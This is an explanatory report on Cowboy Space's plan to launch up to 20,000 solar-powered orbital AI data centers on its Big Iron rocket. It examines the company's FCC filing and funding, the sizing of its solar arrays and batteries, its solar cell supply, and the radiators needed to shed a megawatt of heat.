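# Can Cowboy Space launch 20,000 orbital data centers from 2028?

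## What does Cowboy Space plan to build?

Cowboy Space Corporation is a startup in San Carlos, California, that plans to run AI data centers in low Earth orbit, up to about 2,000 km above the ground. Each data center would be a solar-powered satellite carrying AI chips. The company is also developing a two-stage rocket, Big Iron, to launch them. The rocket's upper stage, the part that reaches orbit, would stay there and become the data center, whereas most rockets' upper stages become scrap after releasing a satellite. In May 2026 Cowboy Space asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellite constellations, for permission to operate up to 20,000 of these satellites under the name Stampede.

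Orbit is attractive for data centers because of the solar power available there. AI data centers need a lot of electricity, and in some American markets their builders wait five to seven years for a grid connection, according to company figures in Nexithon Technologies' *Cowboy Space's Big Iron Turns a Rocket's Upper Stage* (2026). A solar panel in space has no clouds or atmosphere above it and, in the right orbit, almost no night. Other companies also want to put data centers in orbit. SpaceNews' *Cowboy files plans for up to 20,000 orbital data centers* lists applications from SpaceX for up to one million satellites, from the startup Starcloud for 88,000 and from Blue Origin for 51,600. Starcloud intends to fly on Starship, SpaceX's very large reusable rocket, while Cowboy Space wants its own rocket.

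### From power beaming to computing

Baiju Bhatt, a co-founder of the stock-trading app Robinhood, started the company in 2024 as Aetherflux. According to Reim's *Cowboy Space To Build Launch Vehicles, Orbiting AI Data Centers*, it originally planned to collect sunlight with satellites and send the energy to receivers on Earth by laser. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the company turned to computing shortly before its May 2026 funding round, when it also took its present name. The satellites would now use their power on board. This avoids the losses from converting electricity into light and back again, and sending data to Earth takes a far weaker beam than sending power. Cowboy Space is still working on power beaming, and its first test satellite, in orbit since October 2026, carries a power-beaming laser. But in SpaceNews' *Cowboy raises $275 million to build rockets*, Bhatt described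 that mission as "a building block" and said that the long-term business was AI computing.

The May round raised $275 million at a valuation of $2 billion. The venture capital firm Index Ventures led it and had also led a $50 million round thirteen months earlier, according to Warfield (2026), in *Cowboy Raises $275M and Files for 20,000 Orbital Data Centers*. Bhatt puts the total raised at about $365 million, while SatNews (2026) counts roughly $325 million, the sum of those two rounds. Other investors include Breakthrough Energy Ventures, Andreessen Horowitz, NEA, IVP and the defense contractor SAIC. Bhatt and his affiliates hold about 65% of the voting stock. In mid-2026 the company had about 45 employees, according to slides for the FCC by Joseph Yaffe, its chief operating officer and chief legal officer (Yaffe, 2026).

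### One satellite, from factory to service

Workers would build each satellite on the rocket assembly line by fitting GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing, into the rocket's second stage. Cowboy Space treats the stage and the data center as a single vehicle to avoid launching the same structure twice, according to Evertiq's *Cowboy Space raises $275M to advance orbital data centers* (2026). The stage's steel skin, for example, would also serve as a radiator, shedding heat as infrared light. In the FCC slides, Yaffe compares this plan with building a data center on the ground, which requires a site, permits, a utility contract, a building and months of testing, and takes years to open. Cowboy Space would fit the chips, launch, run its checks and start work within weeks. The comparison assumes that the assembly line exists and a rocket is ready to fly.

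The first stage would burn methane with liquid oxygen to lift the vehicle, then separate and land. The company committed to the landing fairly recently. In May, Bhatt said only that it was designing for reuse "where it makes economic sense". The upper stage would continue to orbit, where the nitrogen used to pressurize its tanks would push open two folded solar wings. The satellite would then move to its working altitude, between 700 and 1,000 km.

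Customers would connect to the network by laser. New Space Economy's *Cowboy Space Seeks FCC Approval for Stampede Orbital Data Centers* (2026) describes laser links between satellites and from satellites to the ground, with a narrow band of radio spectrum reserved for launch, emergencies and the end of a satellite's life. Clouds block lasers, so the network would need ground stations in places with different weather. The application form gives the satellites an estimated working life of five years.

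The need for power determines the choice of orbit. At 850 km, the middle of the company's range, a satellite circles the Earth in about 102 minutes. If its path runs through the center of the Earth's shadow, it spends about 35 of those minutes in the dark. A one-megawatt data center on such a path would need batteries that deliver about 0.6 megawatt-hours per orbit (1 MW × 35/60 hours). To recharge them, it would also need a solar array about 50% larger than it would need in constant sunlight.

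A dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit avoids most of this. The satellite passes near both poles and follows the line between day and night, with the Sun always off to one side. The pull of the Earth's equatorial bulge keeps the orbit in this position by slowly rotating its plane. At 850 km, a tilt of about 99 degrees to the equator makes the plane rotate just under one degree a day, or one full turn a year, which matches the Earth's motion around the Sun. Without this rotation, the orbit would stay fixed relative to the stars, and after three months the satellite would be crossing noon and midnight instead. Because the Earth's axis is tilted, satellites at these heights still cross the Earth's shadow for some weeks around one solstice, for up to about 15 minutes per orbit.

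SpaceX also cites more time generating solar power as the reason for the orbits in its application, some of which are sun-synchronous too. According to New Space Economy, Cowboy Space also chose its altitude to limit overlap with other large constellations proposed for this kind of orbit.

### The October 2026 design

Cowboy Space presented its Big Iron rocket on October 26, 2026. *Cowboy Space Reveals Big Iron Data Center Rocket* (Woodburn, 2026) describes a stainless steel rocket 86 m tall, between SpaceX's Falcon 9 (70 m) and Starship (more than 120 m), with a body small enough to travel by road. The first stage has nine engines that each produce 300,000 pounds of thrust, for a total of 2.7 million pounds. The rocket should carry more than 15,000 kg to sun-synchronous orbit. The satellite would measure 132 by 73 m once unfolded, while the International Space Station is 109 m from end to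 end. It would hold five racks of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs, drawing about a megawatt.

Some of these figures differ from what the company and the press had given out over the preceding months.

| | May to August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 20,000 to 25,000 kg | More than 15,000 kg to sun-synchronous orbit |
| Chips | 792 GPUs | Five Vera Rubin racks |
| Power | 1 MW | About 1 MW |
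| Dimensions in orbit | Solar wings of 60 m | 132 by 73 m overall |
| First stage | Reuse undecided | Lands after launch |

The dimensions are consistent, since two 60 m wings with a body between them span roughly 132 m. The mass figures are harder to reconcile because SatNews gave 20 to 25 metric tons as the mass of each satellite, while SpaceNews gave the same range as the rocket's payload capacity. These are separate quantities on an ordinary rocket, whose payload capacity excludes the upper stage, but Big Iron's upper stage is part of the satellite. It is unclear from the published October figure of 15,000 kg whether the stage is included.

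The empty upper stage might weigh 5 to 10 metric tons. This is a rough assumption, based on Falcon 9's upper stage weighing about 4 tons empty and Big Iron being a bigger rocket made of a heavier material. If the 15 tons exclude the stage, the whole satellite weighs 20 to 25 tons, the same as the earlier figure, and the design may not have shrunk. If the 15 tons include the stage, the design has become 25 to 40 percent lighter since the summer with the same one megawatt of power, and only 5 to 10 tons remain for the solar wings, chips, cooling equipment and lasers.

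The first reading seems more likely, because Cowboy Space also offers Big Iron to outside customers, and launch companies normally quote customers the mass they can put on board, without the stage. The agreement with the earlier range is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the stage mass is a guess. The destination may also explain part of the drop. SpaceNews wrote only of capacity "to orbit", and a rocket flying toward the poles gets no help from the Earth's rotation, so it can lift less than on an eastward launch to a lower orbit.

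The answer determines how light the hardware has to be. Engineers measure this as specific power, the watts that equipment generates or radiates per kilogram. A complete satellite that produces a megawatt has a specific power of 40 watts per kilogram if its mass is 25,000 kg, and 67 if its mass is 15,000 kg. If the 15,000 kg includes the stage, the rest of the hardware would have to reach 100 to 200 watts per kilogram overall.

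The GPU count is similarly puzzling. The June slides list 792 GPUs, which would fill exactly eleven of Nvidia's standard 72-GPU Vera Rubin racks, but five of those racks would hold only 360. Each Rubin GPU consists of two large pieces of silicon, and Nvidia for a time counted each piece as a GPU, but even on that count five racks would hold 720. Five identical racks of another design couldn't hold exactly 792 either, because 792 isn't divisible by five. Woodburn reports no GPU count for the new version.

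If Cowboy Space cut the number of GPUs per satellite from 792 to 360, it may be because a megawatt could not power the larger number. Split among 792 GPUs, a megawatt provides about 1,260 watts for each, which must also cover a share of the memory, networking and other electronics. Split among 360, it provides about 2,780 watts. With 360 GPUs, each satellite would have less than half as much computing to sell as the June slides implied, for the same power and the same launch.

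### What "20,000" and "2028" mean

The 20,000 figure comes from the FCC application, and 2028 is the target for the rocket's first flight, though October's news coverage presented the two together.

Cowboy Space applied to the FCC on May 11, 2026, according to the agency's public notice, or May 14, according to press reports. The FCC accepted the application for filing on June 12, which opened the review but did not grant approval. The satellite design was unfinished at the time, and Cowboy Space acknowledged that it would need to modify any license before starting service. The 20,000 figure is a maximum. Yaffe wrote in the application that Stampede could begin commercial operations with a single satellite and would grow over the "following months and years", and Bhatt has said that the constellation's eventual size will depend on the economics seen in the test missions.

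The plan for 20,000 satellites also has no completion date. FCC rules would ordinarily require Cowboy Space to have half of them in orbit within six years and the rest three years later, but the company has asked the agency to waive those rules. If the FCC agrees, Cowboy Space could hold a license for 20,000 satellites and launch only a few dozen.

Wall (2026), in *Cowboy Space unveils 'Big Iron' rocket to launch 20,000 AI data centers*, gives late 2028 as the rocket's target date, and Nexithon Technologies narrows it to December. That date is for a single flight, which would carry a working one-megawatt data center under the plan Bhatt described in May. The company therefore aims to put its first full-size satellite in orbit at the end of 2028 and wants permission to launch as many as 19,999 more, but it has not committed to a pace for launching them.

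At one megawatt each, Stampede's 20,000 satellites would total 20 gigawatts. That equals 400 new data centers of the 50 MW size used in the FCC slides, or about twenty of the biggest AI campuses on the ground, which are on the order of one gigawatt each. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's 2024 report on American data centers estimated that they used 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, an average of 20 gigawatts. Cowboy Space has therefore asked to put into orbit about as much computing power, measured by electricity, as the whole United States was running three years before the application.

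The power planned for each Stampede satellite is also ambitious. The Los Angeles startup Orbital Compute has filed for up to 100,000 satellites with a combined 10 gigawatts, according to Data Center Frontier's *Comparing Space-Driven Data Center Strategies*. That is 100 kilowatts each, a tenth of what Cowboy Space plans for each of its satellites. The 2028 flight, if it succeeds, would add one megawatt, or 2% of the capacity of a 50 MW data center.

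## Can one satellite generate a megawatt?

A satellite could generate a megawatt with existing types of solar cells, but no spacecraft has come close to generating that much. The most powerful array flown belongs to the International Space Station, whose eight original wings produced about 240 kilowatts in full sunlight when they were new. Each Stampede satellite would need about five times as much. The megawatt in the FCC slides covers only computing, and the pumps, lasers and flight computers need power too.

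### The area of the array

Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers about 1,361 watts per square metre. Cells that turn 25% of it into electricity produce 340 watts per square metre, so generating a megawatt takes about 2,940 square metres of cells. A working array has to be larger, and the table below adds the main allowances one at a time. The percentages are assumptions, because Cowboy Space has not published a power budget.

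| Allowance | Assumed size | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| One megawatt at 25% efficiency | | 2,940 m² |
| Pumps, lasers and flight computers | 5% more load | 3,090 m² |
| Wiring and voltage conversion | 8% loss | 3,350 m² |
| Cell ageing over five years | 10% loss | 3,730 m² |
| Pointing errors and shading | 3% loss | 3,840 m² |
| Gaps between cells, and the frame | 10% of the surface | 4,270 m² |

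On these assumptions, each satellite carries about 1.3 megawatts of cells when new. After five years the wings still deliver 1.14 megawatts, which covers the chips, other equipment and wiring losses.

Two other designs give similar areas. The solar wing of WorldView Legion, an Earth-imaging satellite, measures 2.40 by 2.65 m and should still produce 1,651 watts after ten and a half years, or 260 watts per square metre (Yates, 2023). At that rate, 1.14 megawatts would take about 4,400 square metres. Quartz (2026) reports 250 watts per square metre for AI1, SpaceX's first orbital data center design, so the same power would take about 4,600 square metres.

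A rectangle drawn around the whole satellite, including any gaps, would measure 132 by 73 m and cover 9,636 square metres. Cowboy Space's estimated panel area would fill about 44% of it. The share is similar for AI1. SpaceX's *STARMIND* page gives AI1 a wingspan of 70 m and a height of 20 m, a rectangle of 1,400 square metres, and its 150 kilowatts of panels would cover 600 square metres, or 43% of that. If Cowboy Space's satellite had two wings, each 60 m long, each would have to be about 36 m wide.

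The wings could also be the full 73 m wide, which would give them an area of 8,760 square metres. Cells that are only about 12% efficient would then be enough. This would suit a company that wants cheap cells, and according to Yaffe's slides, Cowboy Space was still choosing a cell type in June. Even the smaller estimate is about 1.7 times the area of the Space Station's original wings, which cover roughly 2,500 square metres.

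### The mass of the array

The Space Station's wings are too heavy to copy. Each original wing weighs about 1.1 tons and produced about 31 kilowatts when new, or 28 watts per kilogram. A 1.3-megawatt array built the same way would weigh about 45 tons. The WorldView Legion wing produces much more power for its weight, with 1,651 watts from under 25 kilograms, or at least 66 watts per kilogram. Scaled up to 1.14 megawatts, it would weigh up to 17 tons. Big Iron's published capacity is just over 15 tons, so these wings alone could use all of it.

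Newer designs replace the stiff panel with a thin, flexible blanket of cells. Solestial, a startup in Arizona, makes blankets from silicon, the material used in ordinary rooftop panels. According to the industry directory Factories in Space, the company says a small sample weighed 420 grams per square metre and that its goal is 350. If the cells are 20% efficient, the satellite needs about 5,300 square metres of blanket, weighing 1.9 to 2.2 tons. If the booms, hinges, cables and containers weigh one to two times as much as the blanket, the whole array weighs about 4 to 7 tons.

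| Array | Status | Specific power | Mass for one satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Station, original wings | Flown | 28 W/kg when new | About 45 tons |
| WorldView Legion wing | Flown | At least 66 W/kg after 10.5 years | Up to 17 tons |
| Thin silicon blanket | Proposed, structure assumed | 170 to 310 W/kg after 5 years | 4 to 7 tons |

Cowboy Space therefore needs something close to the blanket design. The estimate depends heavily on the structure, because larger wings need stiffer booms and the sample was only 50 by 7.5 cm. The largest Solestial wings with a published contract are about 50 kilowatts, whereas each Stampede wing would have to deliver about 570 kilowatts. SatNews' *Solestial awarded NASA SBIR Ignite contracts for nexgen solar array* (2023) reports that NASA awarded $849,954 to help develop the Solestial wings.

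The cables would also have to carry more than 33,000 amperes to deliver 1.14 megawatts at 34 volts, the voltage of the WorldView Legion wing, and that would require very heavy conductors. Raising the voltage to 800 volts would cut the current to about 1,400 amperes, but high-voltage arrays can arc in the thin, electrically charged gas around the Earth. The blanket would therefore need better insulation, which adds mass.

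### Unfolding the wings and holding them steady

The wings have to fit inside a rocket that can travel by road. If the space for them is 4 m across, stiff panels 2.5 cm thick with a total area of 4,270 square metres would make a stack 8.5 m tall. A blanket of the same area that packs to 2 mm per layer would make a stack about 70 cm tall, which is another reason to expect a flexible array.

Engineers have flown large blankets in two forms. The Space Station's original wings fold like an accordion, and a mast rises from a canister to pull them out to about 35 m. The newer wings that NASA began adding in 2021 travel rolled up, with springy booms along the edges that straighten as the roll opens. *Silicon Solar Power Modules for Roll Out Deployment* (Herasimenka, Reginevich and colleagues, 2025) presents modules that Solestial is developing for this kind of wing. A Stampede wing 36 m wide would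 also have to fold across its width, or consist of several narrower strips side by side.

Neither Woodburn nor Nexithon Technologies describes how the nitrogen from the tanks would push Cowboy Space's wings open, but it might inflate long tubes or drive pistons. Supplying enough nitrogen for tubes would be easy, since four of them, each 60 m long and 30 cm across, hold about 17 cubic metres and would need only 10 kg at half of atmospheric pressure. Keeping the tubes stiff for five years would be harder, because a speck of debris can puncture them. Their walls would have to harden after inflation, or the satellite would need to carry spare gas. In 1996 NASA inflated a 14 m antenna on three 28 m struts in orbit. The struts reached their intended positions, but the structure moved unpredictably on the way and the antenna never inflated fully.

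Other large structures have failed in different ways. A Space Station wing tore in 2007 while astronauts were extending it, and one of them had to repair it on a spacewalk. In 2021, one of the two round arrays on NASA's Lucy probe stopped just short of fully open and didn't latch. *Who Owns the Night Sky* (2026) reports that NASA's Advanced Composite Solar Sail System began tumbling after deployment in August 2024.

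Other deployments have succeeded. AST SpaceMobile's BlueBird 6 satellite unfolded a 223-square-metre antenna, according to Scientific American's *The largest-ever satellite of its kind just unfurled its wings*. Stampede's wings would have about 19 times that area. A large fleet could tolerate some failures. If one wing jammed on 5% of the satellites, the fleet would lose 2.5% of its power. But if a wing jammed on the first satellite, it would lose half its power, with no astronaut there to fix it.

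The wings have to stay steady once open. The startup Beyond Reach Labs argues in Y Combinator's *Beyond Reach Labs* that existing designs become too flimsy at larger sizes. It is selling an alternative, but its basic point is sound, because a wing's natural frequency falls with the square of its length if stiffness and mass per metre stay the same. A 60 m wing would therefore sway about three times more slowly than a 35 m one. Slow swaying is hard to damp, and each thruster firing can restart it. The satellite would have to turn gently and use small steering mirrors to keep its lasers on target.

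Gravity also tends to rotate a long satellite, because it pulls slightly harder on the end nearer the Earth. For a 5-ton array 132 m long, tilted 45 degrees from the vertical, this torque is about 11 newton-metres. If the array kept a fixed direction in space, its gyroscopes would have to absorb the torque for a quarter of each orbit, requiring roughly twice the capacity of one of the Space Station's large gyroscopes.

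The dawn-dusk orbit avoids this problem because the Sun is off to the side. The satellite can keep its long axis pointing at the Earth, an orientation that gravity holds steady, while the panels still face roughly sunward. But around one solstice, the Sun moves up to about 32 degrees away from straight-on. Panels that don't tilt to follow it would then lose about 15% of their power, well above the 3% allowed in the table.

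### Eclipses and batteries

The eclipses occur around that same solstice. For a perfectly aligned dawn-dusk orbit, the longest eclipse calculated from geometry is about 19 minutes per orbit at 700 km, 16 minutes at 850 km and 13 minutes at 1,000 km. Over the same altitudes, the eclipse season shortens from about twelve weeks to ten and then eight. New Space Economy reports that the sample orbits in the FCC application are between 830 and 860 km, so the 850 km figures are the most relevant.

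A satellite would need about 270 kilowatt-hours from batteries to run a megawatt of chips through a 16-minute eclipse. It would go through nearly a thousand eclipses a year, and batteries last longer if they discharge only partway. If they use half their capacity and store 150 watt-hours per kilogram, they would weigh about 3.6 tons, almost as much as the lightest array above.

Pausing the chips during eclipses is probably better. The satellite would still need power for its flight computers, heaters and radios, but supplying 50 kilowatts for 16 minutes takes only about 180 kg of batteries on the same assumptions. The eclipses at 850 km add up to roughly 200 hours a year, so the pauses would reduce the satellite's computing time by about 2%. They would also repeatedly heat and cool the electronics, which can crack solder joints.

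Customers could keep their service if another satellite can take over their work. The company could put half the fleet in orbits that cross the equator northward at dawn and the other half in orbits that cross it northward at dusk. The two halves would then have their eclipse seasons around opposite solstices.

### Where the cells would come from

In the June slides, Yaffe reported that Cowboy Space had bought machinery for "10MW+ PV manufacturing". The slide gives no period, but manufacturers normally rate such equipment by its yearly output, so the figure probably means 10 megawatts a year. At 1.3 megawatts per satellite, the machines could supply seven or eight satellites a year at full production, the first after about seven weeks.

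The full constellation would need about 26 gigawatts of cells (20,000 × 1.3 megawatts), or 2,600 years of production at that rate. Once it was complete, a five-year working life would mean replacing 4,000 satellites a year, which would take 5.2 gigawatts of new cells.

Specialist space suppliers make far too few solar cells to fill the gap. Most satellites use III-V cells, made from elements such as gallium and arsenic, which convert about 30% of sunlight into electricity but are expensive. Solestial puts the world's capacity for making them at around 1 megawatt a year, according to CleanTechnica's *US Space Solar Startup Readies Radiation-Hardened Solar Cells for Mass Production* (2024). Solestial competes with the makers of these cells and may have picked a low figure, but even ten times that capacity would supply only about eight Stampede satellites a year.

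Silicon solar production for space is also at an early stage. mPower Technology opened a line in New York that can make 1 megawatt a year and planned to reach 2 megawatts by mid-2026 (Evertiq, *First automated high-volume space-solar production line launched in US*, 2025). If Cowboy Space's own machines work as rated, they would make at least five times as much as mPower's expanded line.

Ordinary silicon is abundant by comparison. Touriño Jacobo (2026), in *Qcells begins solar cell production at 3.3GW vertically integrated US facility*, reports that Qcells' factory in Georgia has a capacity of 3.3 gigawatts a year. It could make the cells for the full constellation in about eight years. Energy Central's *SpaceX Aims to Build 10-Gigawatt Solar Factory Near Austin* puts American solar manufacturing capacity at around 60 gigawatts a year, and world output is several hundred.

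But the glass and frames on rooftop panels are too heavy for orbit, and radiation between 700 and 1,000 km wears out standard silicon faster than it does at the lower altitudes where most satellites fly. Solestial says its cells repair radiation damage in sunlight at temperatures as low as 65°C, which would help if the repair keeps working for five years in these orbits. To keep a full fleet supplied, Cowboy Space would still have to turn cheap cells into light, durable blankets at about 500 times the rate of its present machines.

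SpaceX is planning for that kind of volume. Permit filings show a factory in Bastrop, Texas, with two floors that would each make 5 gigawatts of cells, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Aims to Build 10-Gigawatt Solar Factory Near Austin* (2026). Production equipment may be harder to get than silicon. Energy Central reports that the Chinese government blocked an order for advanced solar manufacturing machines that Tesla, Elon Musk's car and energy company, had placed with Suzhou Maxwell Technologies.

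## Can the satellite get rid of a megawatt of heat?

A satellite could shed a megawatt of heat, but the rocket's skin would radiate only about a fifth of it. Separate radiators would have to shed the rest, and nobody has flown radiators this large that are light enough for Big Iron.

### Why heat leaves only as infrared light

Almost all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, because the chip computes by moving charge through billions of tiny switches that have electrical resistance. The results carry away almost no energy. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), a critical study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also treats the energy in the laser light that carries data off the satellite as negligible. Even the power-beaming laser that Cowboy Space finished in 2025 emits only about 1.3 kilowatts, according to Yaffe's slides. Pumps and voltage converters add more heat, so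 the satellite would have to shed about 1.1 megawatts in total.

A data center on the ground passes its heat to air or water. A satellite has neither around it, so its heat can leave only as infrared light, which every warm surface emits. The amount follows the Stefan–Boltzmann law:

P = εσA(T⁴ − T₀⁴)

P is the heat shed, in watts, and A is the area of the surface, in square metres. T is the temperature of the surface and T₀ the temperature of its surroundings, both in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273). The emissivity, ε, is the heat the surface radiates as a fraction, from 0 to 1, of what a perfect emitter would radiate at the same temperature. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power.

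Deep space is at about 3 kelvins, so T₀⁴ is close to zero. A white-painted surface at 60°C, or 333 kelvins, with an emissivity of 0.9 therefore emits 0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 333⁴, or about 630 watts per square metre. Radiating one megawatt at that rate takes about 1,600 square metres of surface. A flat panel emits from both faces, so 800 square metres of panel would be enough.

Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so a cooler radiator must be larger. At 40°C the same surface emits about 490 watts per square metre, and radiating a megawatt takes 2,050 square metres. At 20°C it takes 2,650 square metres.

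These figures leave out the heat that the radiator absorbs from the Sun and the Earth. White paint absorbs roughly a tenth of the sunlight that hits it, or 136 watts per square metre when it faces the Sun. In a dawn-dusk orbit, panels can avoid most of this by staying edge-on to the Sun, with one face pointing forward along the orbit and the other backward. Heat from the Earth is harder to avoid. The Earth emits about 240 watts per square metre of infrared light and, at 850 km, fills about 21% of the effective view from each face, so each face absorbs about 45 watts per square metre (240 × 0.21 × 0.9). That leaves 585 watts per square metre for shedding the satellite's own heat, so 1.1 megawatts takes about 1,880 square metres of surface, or 940 square metres of two-sided panel.

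The solar wings would also hinder cooling, because they block part of the radiators' view of space and emit infrared light of their own. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) lists this problem among the limits on cooling, along with blockage by antennas. Turyshev allows for blocked views and absorbed heat, and his main example needs 2,500 square metres of radiator for a megawatt of computing.

SpaceWar makes a much more pessimistic estimate from the International Space Station, which sheds 70 kilowatts through 422 square metres of radiator. At that rate, 166 watts per square metre, a megawatt would need about 6,000 square metres. But ammonia leaves the Station's radiators at about −40°C, and a surface at 60°C emits about four times as much heat as one that cold. The Station is a better guide to the weight and reliability of radiators than to the area hot chips would need.

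### The rocket's skin as a radiator

Cowboy Space has not published the length or diameter of the upper stage whose steel skin would serve as a radiator. If the stage is 5 m wide and 25 m long, its side has an area of about 390 square metres (π × 5 × 25). At 60°C and an emissivity of 0.9, it emits about 247 kilowatts, a quarter of a megawatt. The stage may be narrower than 5 m, because the rocket has to travel by road. Falcon 9 is 3.7 m wide, and a 25 m stage of that width would emit only about 180 kilowatts. Even the complete 86 m rocket would have only about 1,350 square metres of skin at a width of 5 m.

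A hotter skin would shed more heat, but it would have to reach about 200°C to emit a full megawatt. Moving heat from a chip at 80°C to a skin at 200°C requires a heat pump, which works like a refrigerator. A heat pump with half the theoretical maximum efficiency would need about a megawatt of extra electricity to move 1.1 megawatts of heat from 50°C to 200°C. That electricity would also turn into heat, so the skin would need to be hotter still.

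The skin would also need a white coating, because clean stainless steel has an emissivity of perhaps 0.1 to 0.3, and at 0.2 the whole stage would shed only about 55 kilowatts. The coating would have to survive both the cold of the propellant tanks and the heat of the climb through the atmosphere.

Steel also conducts heat poorly. In a skin 2 mm thick, coolant tubes would have to run about every 7 cm to keep the metal between them nearly as warm as the coolant, which would take more than 5 km of tubing. Even then, the skin would radiate about 10% less heat because the strips between tubes would be cooler, and its coated surface would absorb about 35 kilowatts from the Sun and the Earth. That would leave the skin removing about 190 kilowatts of the satellite's heat.

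The other 910 kilowatts would have to leave through something else. Yaffe's June slides list "Radiators" as a separate part of the satellite, which suggests that the company planned for this at the time. Radiating 910 kilowatts at 60°C would take about 780 square metres of two-sided panel. The published dimensions leave room for that. If one panel extends from each end of a 25 m body to make up the satellite's 73 m width, each would be 24 m long and would need to be about 16 m wide.

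### From the chips to the radiator

Heat has to pass through several layers to reach the radiator, and the temperature drops at each step. The heat flows from the chip into a cold plate, a metal block with channels for liquid. A pump carries the warm liquid to the radiator, where the heat spreads through the metal and leaves as infrared light.

The chip limits how hot the radiator can run. Modern chips slow themselves down at about 83 to 85°C, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), an optimistic assessment from a research organization. Liquid coolant normally runs 15 to 25°C below the chip, and Forethought puts the coolant's practical ceiling at 40 to 60°C. The 60°C surface in the example above is therefore close to the best case. Turyshev similarly argues that a radiator at 77°C would leave very little room for the temperature drops between the chip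 and the radiator.

An average can also hide local overheating. In simulations in *Space-CIM* (2026), limited radiator capacity caused hotspots in GPUs and the memory beside them, forcing the GPUs to slow down. The study favors chips that calculate inside their memory, but Cowboy Space plans to use Nvidia's GPUs.

Ammonia is a reasonable coolant for the outside of the satellite. It freezes at −78°C, whereas water would freeze if the chips paused during an eclipse. A light radiator with no heat coming in could cool to around −50°C in 16 minutes, assuming the panel, pipes and coolant weigh about 4 kg per square metre. The water-cooled satellites in *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) depend on constant sunlight to keep the water from freezing.

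Ammonia is hard to use near the chips because it corrodes copper, the usual material for cold plates, and needs high pressure to stay liquid when warm. At 60°C it needs about 26 times atmospheric pressure, far more than a rocket's thin propellant tanks can hold, so it would have to flow through narrow tubes. Above 132°C it can't be a liquid at any pressure, so it couldn't be a liquid coolant for a 200°C skin either. Cowboy Space may need two loops, like the Space Station, which uses water inside and ammonia outside. The temperature would drop a few more degrees across the heat exchanger between them.

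According to Woodburn, the ammonia would double as propellant. The first stage burns methane, so the ammonia is probably for the satellite's own thrusters. Any ammonia the thrusters use is no longer available for cooling, so the satellite would have to keep enough in the loop for as long as the chips run. Once the chips shut down for good, the satellite could use the remaining ammonia to leave orbit.

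The pump power looks manageable. Each kilogram of liquid ammonia absorbs about 4.9 kilojoules per degree, so carrying 1.1 megawatts with a 10°C temperature rise takes a flow of about 22 kg per second. If the pumps are 50% efficient and have to overcome a pressure drop of two atmospheres, they use about 16 kilowatts. That fits within the 50 kilowatts allowed above for pumps, lasers and flight computers.

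A smaller temperature rise would let the radiator run hotter on average, but the ammonia would have to flow faster. Halving the rise to 5°C would double the flow and raise pump power to about 125 kilowatts, because pump power grows roughly with the cube of the flow in a given set of pipes. Letting the ammonia boil would avoid the need for such a fast flow. About 1 kg per second would be enough, since each kilogram absorbs about 1,050 kilojoules as it evaporates at 50°C. But liquid and vapor are harder to keep apart without gravity, and Turyshev expects a boiling system to be more complex and to need more protection against faults.

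### Leaks and punctures

A coolant leak could end the satellite's working life. In December 2022, a hole less than a millimetre wide drained the coolant from a Soyuz capsule docked at the Space Station, and the Russian space agency blamed a micrometeoroid. When one of the Station's ammonia pumps failed in 2010, astronauts needed three spacewalks to replace it. A Stampede satellite would have to survive such failures without repairs.

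Turyshev gives the chance of no punctures as e^(−φAT), where φ is the rate of punctures per square metre per year, A is the exposed area in square metres and T is the time in years. The rate depends on the orbit and on how well the tubes are protected. If it were one puncture per 10,000 square metres per year, a radiator of 2,500 square metres would have 1.25 punctures on average in five years, and a 29% chance of none.

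With a single coolant loop, any of those punctures could drain the whole system. If the company divided the radiator into 20 loops with separate valves, punctures at the same rate would disable about 6% of the cooling over five years, and the satellite could compensate by running its chips a little slower. But the extra valves, pipes and sensors would add mass, and all 20 loops would still have to collect heat from the same five racks.

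*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) instead proposes spreading the chips across the back of the solar array, so that each panel sheds its own heat at 20 to 30°C without pumps. At the proposed 370 watts per square metre, 1.1 megawatts would need about 3,000 square metres, less than the 4,270 square metres estimated above for Stampede's solar wings. But the GPUs would be tens of metres apart, and Nvidia's racks depend on very fast connections between 72 GPUs in one cabinet. Cowboy Space has chosen to keep the racks, so it has to carry the heat away from them.

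### How much the radiators would weigh

Forethought makes the strongest case that cooling would not make the satellite too heavy. It estimates that lightweight carbon-fibre panels could shed about 170 to 360 watts per kilogram, including the mass of pipes and pumps, compared with about 13 on the Space Station. That would cut the radiators from 77 tons per megawatt to between 3 and 6.

| Radiator | Status | Specific power | Mass per megawatt |
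|---|---|---|---|
| Space Station | Flown | 13 W/kg | 77 tons |
| NASA carbon composite | Tested on the ground | About 90 W/kg, estimated by Forethought | 11 tons |
| Forethought, 20°C panels | Proposed | 175 W/kg | 5.7 tons |
| Forethought, 40°C panels | Proposed | 360 W/kg | 2.8 tons |
| *Tether-Based Architecture* | Proposed, in 2 kW units | 400 W/kg | 2.5 tons |

About half of the improvement between Forethought's two cases comes from thinner panels, which weigh 1.6 kg per square metre instead of 2.4. Most of the rest comes from running the panels at 40°C instead of 20°C. In both cases, pipes and pumps add 50% to the mass of the panels.

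Forethought's calculation contains an error, but it doesn't change the conclusion. White paint absorbs 9% of sunlight, and Forethought assumes it absorbs the same share of the Earth's infrared light. A surface that emits infrared well also absorbs it well, so the infrared share should be about 92%, and Turyshev's formula accounts for this. But Forethought also assumes full sunlight on one face, which a panel in a dawn-dusk orbit can mostly avoid. A panel at 20°C with no direct sunlight sheds a net total of about 680 watts per square metre, even after absorbing the Earth's infrared on both faces. That is slightly more than Forethought's 633.

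*AsterMind V1* (2026) cites a similar figure from another design, in which 4 square metres of two-sided panel shed 4 kilowatts at 45°C. That estimate assumes both sides face deep space, so it leaves out the heat the panel would absorb from the Earth.

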